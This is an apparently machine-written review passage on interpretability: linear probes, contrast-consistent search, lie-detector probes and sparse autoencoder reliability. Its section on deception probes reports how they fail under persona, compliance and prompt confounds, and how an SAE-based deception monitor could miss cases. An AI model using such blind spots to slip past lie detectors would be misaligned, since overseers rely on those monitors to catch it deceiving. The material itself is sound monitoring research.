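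These interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board, but they don't show which set of labels it uses. At any one moment in a game, changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner, so both methods should succeed, and they did about equally well. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from the linear probes and from some attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even steps. The rules also make these labels plausible because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, working out a legal move requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's.

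Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", and add that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a network that computes gravity had a neuron whose value was the square of a distance, one could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Their own labels do not explain everything about Othello-GPT either, since they found that it also linearly encodes which discs have just been flipped. Late in the game, the network often predicts moves correctly at an earlier layer than it represents the whole board correctly, which suggests that it has another way of finding legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) supports the basic finding that such networks represent the board, reporting it for seven language models trained on the game.

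### Properties that can be decoded but are not needed

In Othello-GPT, the researchers' first labels were at least closely related to something the network uses. But a probe can also succeed on a property that doesn't help with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help a model choose between the answers. They made similar subsets in which all subjects, or all objects, were singular, and trained several sentence encoders on each subset. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the full dataset, where the property did vary.

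Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. The accuracies below are for one of the encoders, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four encoders and three properties, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Memorised words cannot explain these results, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set.

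Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the same encoder's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% after training on the full dataset. This was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In an artificial task, they had a network compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. These models were small by current standards, but one clear case is enough to show that a property can be decodable without being useful for the task.

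Amnesic probing, the method used in the part-of-speech experiments on BERT described earlier, addresses this problem by erasing a property and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues also erased named-entity types and phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer. BERT predicted about 94% of unmasked words correctly before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After equal random removal |
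|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries in BERT, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's prediction of unmasked words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information only in earlier layers. The result is less clear for masked words, the kind BERT learned to predict. Erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy on masked words by about 0.6 points more than random removal did, and erasing phrase ends lowered it by about 1.1 points more.

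Across the six properties studied, the correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage done by erasing it was only 0.085, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

The team checked how much unrelated information the erasure had removed by giving the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retraining the output layer. For named entities, accuracy recovered fully. For grammatical dependency labels, accuracy rose from 7.1% to only 73.8%, because the method had removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and a lot of unrelated information with them.

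### Searching for truth without labels

If the researcher's labels are the problem, one solution is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a language model "knows" even when its output is false or no human knows the right answer. Instead of labels, their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argued that few other features in a model would have this structure.

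The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, with x⁺ as the question answered "Yes" and x⁻ as the same question answered "No". Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", removes the obvious difference in wording. A linear probe followed by a squashing function then assigns each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

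[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The right-hand term requires one of them to be close to zero, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time. The probe then divides the questions into two groups, and for their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding questions with wrong answers before the prompt, to mislead the models, hardly affected most of them but lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that CCS had found something other than the model's output.

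*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logic does not single out truth. For any division of the questions into two groups, let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the left-hand term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the right-hand term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. Every division therefore achieves zero loss, whether it is based on truth or on the number of letters in the question. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every division, or that training would find it. The division that training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

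Their experiments tested this on several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard clustering methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did CCS in many of its 50 runs, some of which separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's activations still contained information about whether they were positive or negative.

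In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and her opinion on the final question had to be inferred. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The clustering methods mostly gave the correct answers in this experiment.

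Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe that seems to track Alice's opinion might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer at the end of the prompt. The same caution applies to the "Banana" result. The added word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a linear probe that detected only that word would give both halves the same probability and fail the consistency test. The activations must therefore contain some combination of the added word and the answer, much as "mine" combines colour and turn.

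Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to remain even with further logical requirements. A model that predicts human text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as relying on the assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge.

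### Lie detectors and what their training data have in common

Most current probes for truth and deception do use labels, and they have a problem similar to that of a colour probe trained only on odd-numbered steps. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem for probes trained on cases where the model is expected to answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

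von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight such probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models. They gave the models 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each persona answered about 100 questions, and the same model answered them again as a helpful assistant. This produced 8,916 responses. The researchers defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant.

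In the basic test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a "shared prompt" version, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt. Three further tests reversed correlations that are common in training data:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
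- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, without any instruction to express it.
- **Compliance:** the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama. Values below 0.5 mean that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe was trained to separate | Basic | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
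|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
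| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the compliant false answer above the true one. In their training data, truthful answers were usually also the expected ones. The new probe's training data add questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, which separates truth from compliance and likelihood. The probe's score with the shared prompt is better evidence than its perfect scores on the three added tests, which von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those confounds.

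Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three added tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so some unidentified factor was misleading it. The tests also covered only single exchanges, whereas models tend to drift into other personas over long conversations.

The controls also don't settle which concept the new probe tracks. The researchers discarded every question on which the default assistant disagreed with the facts. For all remaining questions, "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" are the same label, so the persona test cannot show which of them the probe tracks. The difference matters for a lie detector, because a model that repeats an error it has learned is not lying. The definition of a lie is also a choice. Von Klinski and colleagues justify theirs on safety grounds, because users see the same false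 content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Some of the failures in the table would count as successes if lying were defined relative to the active persona's beliefs.

### Emotions from a fixed list

Emotion research starts from an even longer list of human concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories for each. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. To reduce confounds, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

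To test whether the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, the researchers changed only the dose in prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion vectors' activation changed with the danger. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

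In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) examined how much of the decoding evidence could come from word associations alone. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which are the same in every context, and represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories that another model had written about twelve emotions under the same instructions, including a ban on naming the emotion. Static vectors still identified the emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, evidently because stories about the same emotion share vocabulary even when they never name it.

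Barenholtz notes that his baseline does not address the interventions. The interventions are good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but they don't show that the model divides emotions into these 171 kinds. The procedure produces a vector for every word on the list, and Sofroniew and colleagues say a similar procedure could extract many other concepts, including some that hardly apply to a language model, such as physical soreness.

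### The case for probes as detectors

A mismatch between the probe's labels and the model's variables matters little to someone who only wants a warning signal. The non-linear probe on Othello-GPT predicts the colour of discs with over 98% accuracy, whether or not the network has a variable for colour. Ravichander and colleagues similarly allow that a probe can show what information is available for later use, regardless of how it got there. For deception, *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested on new cases of strategic deception.

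A probe used as a detector is reliable only where the correlation it learned still holds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in a deception probe's performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each.

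Even a consistent error is hard to correct without knowing what the probe tracks. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested was built from a model's "Yes" and "No" answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?" It scored 0.196 in the basic persona test, so reversing its output would give a respectable 0.804. With the shared prompt, however, the reversed probe would score 0.345.

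## What sparse autoencoders assume about concepts, and whether two of them agree

Most of the probes described so far began with labels that someone chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so researchers often treat its latents as the model's own features. One way to test that claim is to work out which arrangements of concepts an SAE could recover. Another is to train several SAEs on the same network and check whether they learn the same latents.

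### What each type of encoder can pick out

The directions d_j make up one half of an SAE, the decoder. The other half, the encoder, sets the strength of each latent. For an activation x, it gives latent j a score v_j = w_j·x + b_j, where w_j is a second direction belonging to that latent, and then applies a rule g that turns most of the scores into zeros. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the common rules are projections or are built from them. A projection replaces the scores v with the nearest point in some allowed set S:

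g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

In a ReLU encoder, S contains every vector without negative entries, so negative scores become zero. In a TopK encoder, vectors in S must also have at most k non-zero entries, so the encoder keeps only the k largest scores. A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own threshold and sets scores below it to zero. An encoder's rule for zeroing scores determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. A latent can match a concept only if a region of that shape can contain the concept's activations and exclude all others.

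| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same dimension |
| SpaDE | Near a learned reference point | Concepts lie some distance apart |

The dimension of a concept here is the number of directions in which its activations vary. A TopK encoder uses the same k for every input, so it cannot give more latents to a concept with a higher dimension. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid both restrictions. It scores each latent by the squared distance between x and a reference point w_j, then projects the negated distances onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one. Vectors in that set can have any number of non-zero entries, so the number of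 active latents can vary with the input.

The limits of flat boundaries can be stated exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples C and call everything else D. For a finite dataset, one ReLU latent can separate C from D if and only if

Conv(C) ∩ Conv(D) = ∅

where Conv, the convex hull, is the smallest region without dents that contains a set. A group of latents that must all be active together needs only Conv(C) ∩ D = ∅. Suppose a cluster of activations has a ring of other activations around it. No single flat boundary cuts off the cluster, but several can fence it in. No number of them can isolate the ring in this way, because its convex hull contains the cluster. These results concern what suitable weights could represent, and training may not find such weights.

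Hindupur and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data. They placed clusters of points in a plane, some too close to the origin for a straight line to separate from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK's scores were about equal on the two and not especially high. SpaDE scored 1 on both, although it split one cluster in two. In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension, while the other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to some extent.

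They then tested the autoencoders on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech differed in dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched each part of speech best at a different level of sparsity, while SpaDE's best latents matched them all perfectly. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE also had latents that perfectly matched four of ten classes of photograph, including French horns and a fish, the tench.

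The artificial tests are convincing because the researchers made the clusters and knew the right answer. The results on trained networks are weaker evidence about the networks' own concepts, since F1 measures agreement with classes that people chose. Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE for the two properties they tested, and used only concepts that exclude one another. They don't present SpaDE as the best design in general.

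### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously or repeat in a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one item in sentence templates, such as a day, a colour or a temperature, and plotted the resulting activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a ring, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement. One direction cannot represent a ring, so an SAE needs several latents to represent it.

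In the best outcome, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the shape, with no more latents than the shape has dimensions. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch of the shape, with little overlap. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial data made of known shapes, TopK dictionaries captured the shapes best when k, the number of latents active per input, was about four. Lower values led to shattering and higher values to dilution.

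Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found dilution, with reconstruction still improving as they added latents well beyond the dimension of each shape. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents tied to the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried the decade. For days of the week, latents favoured particular days, and the borders between their regions depended on the encoder's design. TopK divided the space by angle, and ReLU divided it by straight cuts. Someone reading these latents one at a time would find a "Wednesday" feature but would not learn that the model places Wednesday on a ring.

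To find which latents belong together, the team recorded whether each latent i was active (s_i = 1) or not (s_i = −1) and fitted a model borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The h terms account for how often each latent is active, so J_ij measures the direct tendency of two latents to be active together or to exclude each other. For three test concepts, grouping latents by J put the right ones together, but grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions did not. Grouping by J also revealed a set of latents for uncertainty in scientific measurement, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

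The shapes also partly reflect the analyst's choices. The team picked the concepts and wrote texts that varied mainly in one respect, which makes a clean curve more likely. The smooth change in predictions is better evidence that the model uses the shapes.

### Splitting and absorption

Other problems arise when one concept contains another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied words and their first letters in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Researchers call this feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one as dictionaries grow. Chanin and colleagues consider it fairly harmless, because a reader can easily recognise both halves.

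Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could detect its first letter from the activation. Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.) But latent 1085 was about five times as strong on "short" as latent 6510 was when active, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

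Removing latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing everything in latent 1085 except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The narrow latent 1085 had absorbed the general concept, and latent 6510 meant something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and perhaps other words".

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose the network adds a direction a for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction b for the word "short", each of length one, so that the activation for "short" is a + b. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (a + b)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Because "short" always starts with S, b never occurs without a, so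 merging them adds no reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features. An SAE recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They brought the concept "starts with S" to the model, but their ablation showed that the corresponding direction affects spelling even on the word where the "S" latent is inactive. In this case, the dictionary failed to capture something that was present in the model.

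### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough SAE would find a complete and unique list of indivisible features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical and test for it with SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compared each latent's decoder direction with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and called the latent novel if the highest cosine similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had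 been missing information. Adding the others tended to make the reconstruction worse because it then included the same information twice, so the researchers had to remove their counterparts from the smaller SAE when adding them.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several in the smaller one, suggesting that they were combinations of those smaller-dictionary latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover these, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

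To take such combinations apart, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described the first SAE's 49,152 latents using 2,304 latents of its own, with about four active for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

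The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving almost half unexplained. Because it is itself an SAE, it also represents its inputs as sparse sums, and it would produce some breakdown of this kind even if the model stored Einstein as a single unit. The experiment shows that the latents of a large dictionary can be divided, but not that the smaller pieces are the model's real units.

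Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found much more agreement across dictionary sizes. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Two latents matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

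Splitting also partly reversed as dictionaries grew. The best latent for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate at first and then improved. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones, so they suspect splitting comes mainly from forcing a dictionary to be too sparse. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that changing size or sparsity alone was unlikely to eliminate absorption. The studies used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues mostly measured the best latent's average fit to a concept, which can be high even if the latent misses a few words like "short".

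### Dictionaries from different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping the network, data and design fixed, to test whether SAEs find a single decomposition of a network. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

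Two TopK dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger k reduced it. ReLU dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

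Unmatched latents could still be meaningful. A language model described one as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the latent's activity. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So a clear description does not indicate that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of features "truly used" by the model.

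Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures. The smaller dictionary and the different model and location are more likely explanations than the looser pairing, which probably made little difference because one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches.

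The table compares several designs on the same layer. Variance explained measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.

| Encoder | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

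Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles.

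The main directions that summarised the unstable latents in one run also summarised those of other runs nearly as well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. They tested this idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a given feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the random starting weights determine which set a run learns.

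This mechanism is plausible, though it fits GPT-2 less well than the artificial data. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the space, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier provides better evidence. It was trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

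### What a match means

All these rates depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, from the average similarity to the nearest latent up to the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. Nearly all the studies use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which is far above what two random directions would reach in a space with hundreds of dimensions but still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched latents.

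Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a test based on what latents do. After pairing latents from two seeds by their decoder directions, Li removed each one separately from the activations of an image model and recorded the change in the model's output. If δ is the change from removing the first latent and δ′ the change from removing its partner, the error is

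ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none did.

The same error, measured at the layer where the SAE operates, has a simple form:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the latents agree in when and how strongly they activate, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.7, the layer error cannot fall below 0.51, even if ρ is 1 and r takes its best value. In Li's data, a cut-off of 0.25 on this error predicted the result of the output test for at least 98.7% of pairs. Two latents that barely count as the same feature under the usual threshold would therefore almost always fail the output test.

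The pass rates might rise with more training. Li's dictionaries were trained on only 4,000 images, or at most about a million activations, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement grows as training continues.

### How the training data shape a dictionary

The network's activations also depend on the texts or images a researcher feeds it. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, raises the concern that SAE features belong to the dataset rather than the model. In one example, a language model never saw Wikipedia during training, but an SAE is trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE might well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style because it helps compress the activations, even though the model has no dedicated direction for that style. In another example, an SAE trained on games learns a "strategic deception"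 latent, but the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics, so a monitor built on the latent misses deception in other settings. Both examples are hypothetical, and the post describes its concern as tentative.

To measure how much the training data matter, Peng and colleagues trained SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five datasets, some of them overlapping, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and usually close to none. A good part of an SAE dictionary therefore stays the same when the data change, but 41% to 74% does not. Some of that mismatch could come from the randomness of training rather than the data.

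The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

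| Encoder | Training tokens | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After training on 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the versions trained on 500 million, but only 2.2% of their BatchTopK latents strictly matched. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents would reappear in another run. The true agreement between independent runs may be even lower. In two of three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from different random weights.

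Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. One sampled at random, and the other chose activations as far apart from one another as possible, which favoured unusually large ones. The second method gave latents whose descriptions scored better in 79% of comparisons, but its reconstruction was worse. A researcher who judged dictionaries by how easy they are to describe would therefore tend to prefer the one trained on a less representative sample.

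### An arbitrary basis or a product of the method

The disagreement between dictionaries has two readings. One is that the network has a definite structure, which SAEs describe in different but equivalent ways, much as two maps can use different grids. The other is that the method creates the units, and the network's activations only limit which units will work.

Several results favour the first reading. The latents that matter most for reconstruction and prediction tend to reappear, many directions persist across sizes and datasets, and even the unstable latents occupy similar regions from run to run. Curved concepts make disagreement between runs unsurprising, since an SAE can cover a ring with latents in many ways. The large stable set also disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, so it clearly depends on what the network has learned.

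But this defends only the structure, not the individual latents. If two runs divide the same region differently, we have no reason to think one set of directions is more the model's own than the other, and a latent's name describes how that run divided the region. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly found that no setting stood out when the sparsity penalty was varied. Accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, which the paper took as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

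Agreement between runs also does not establish that a latent is one of the model's own concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats such agreement as a prerequisite for recovering true concepts, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right. But two runs can agree and both be wrong, because changing the seed does not change the encoder's assumptions or the sparsity penalty. ReLU dictionaries were the most stable in the comparison on GPT-2, but in the tests by Hindupur and colleagues they could not isolate concepts that a flat boundary does not separate. Absorption could also recur across runs, since the penalty rewards merging "short" with "starts with S" whatever the random starting weights. Any number of runs could therefore agree on an "S" latent that misses "short".

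## How features get their names

Latents and neurons usually get their names from lists of the passages where they are most active. These lists leave out cases where the name fits but the latent or neuron is inactive. For example, a latent in Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on "short", an exception that anyone reading only such a list would have missed.

### From examples to a label

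People used to read these passages and write the labels themselves. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Researchers call this automated interpretation.

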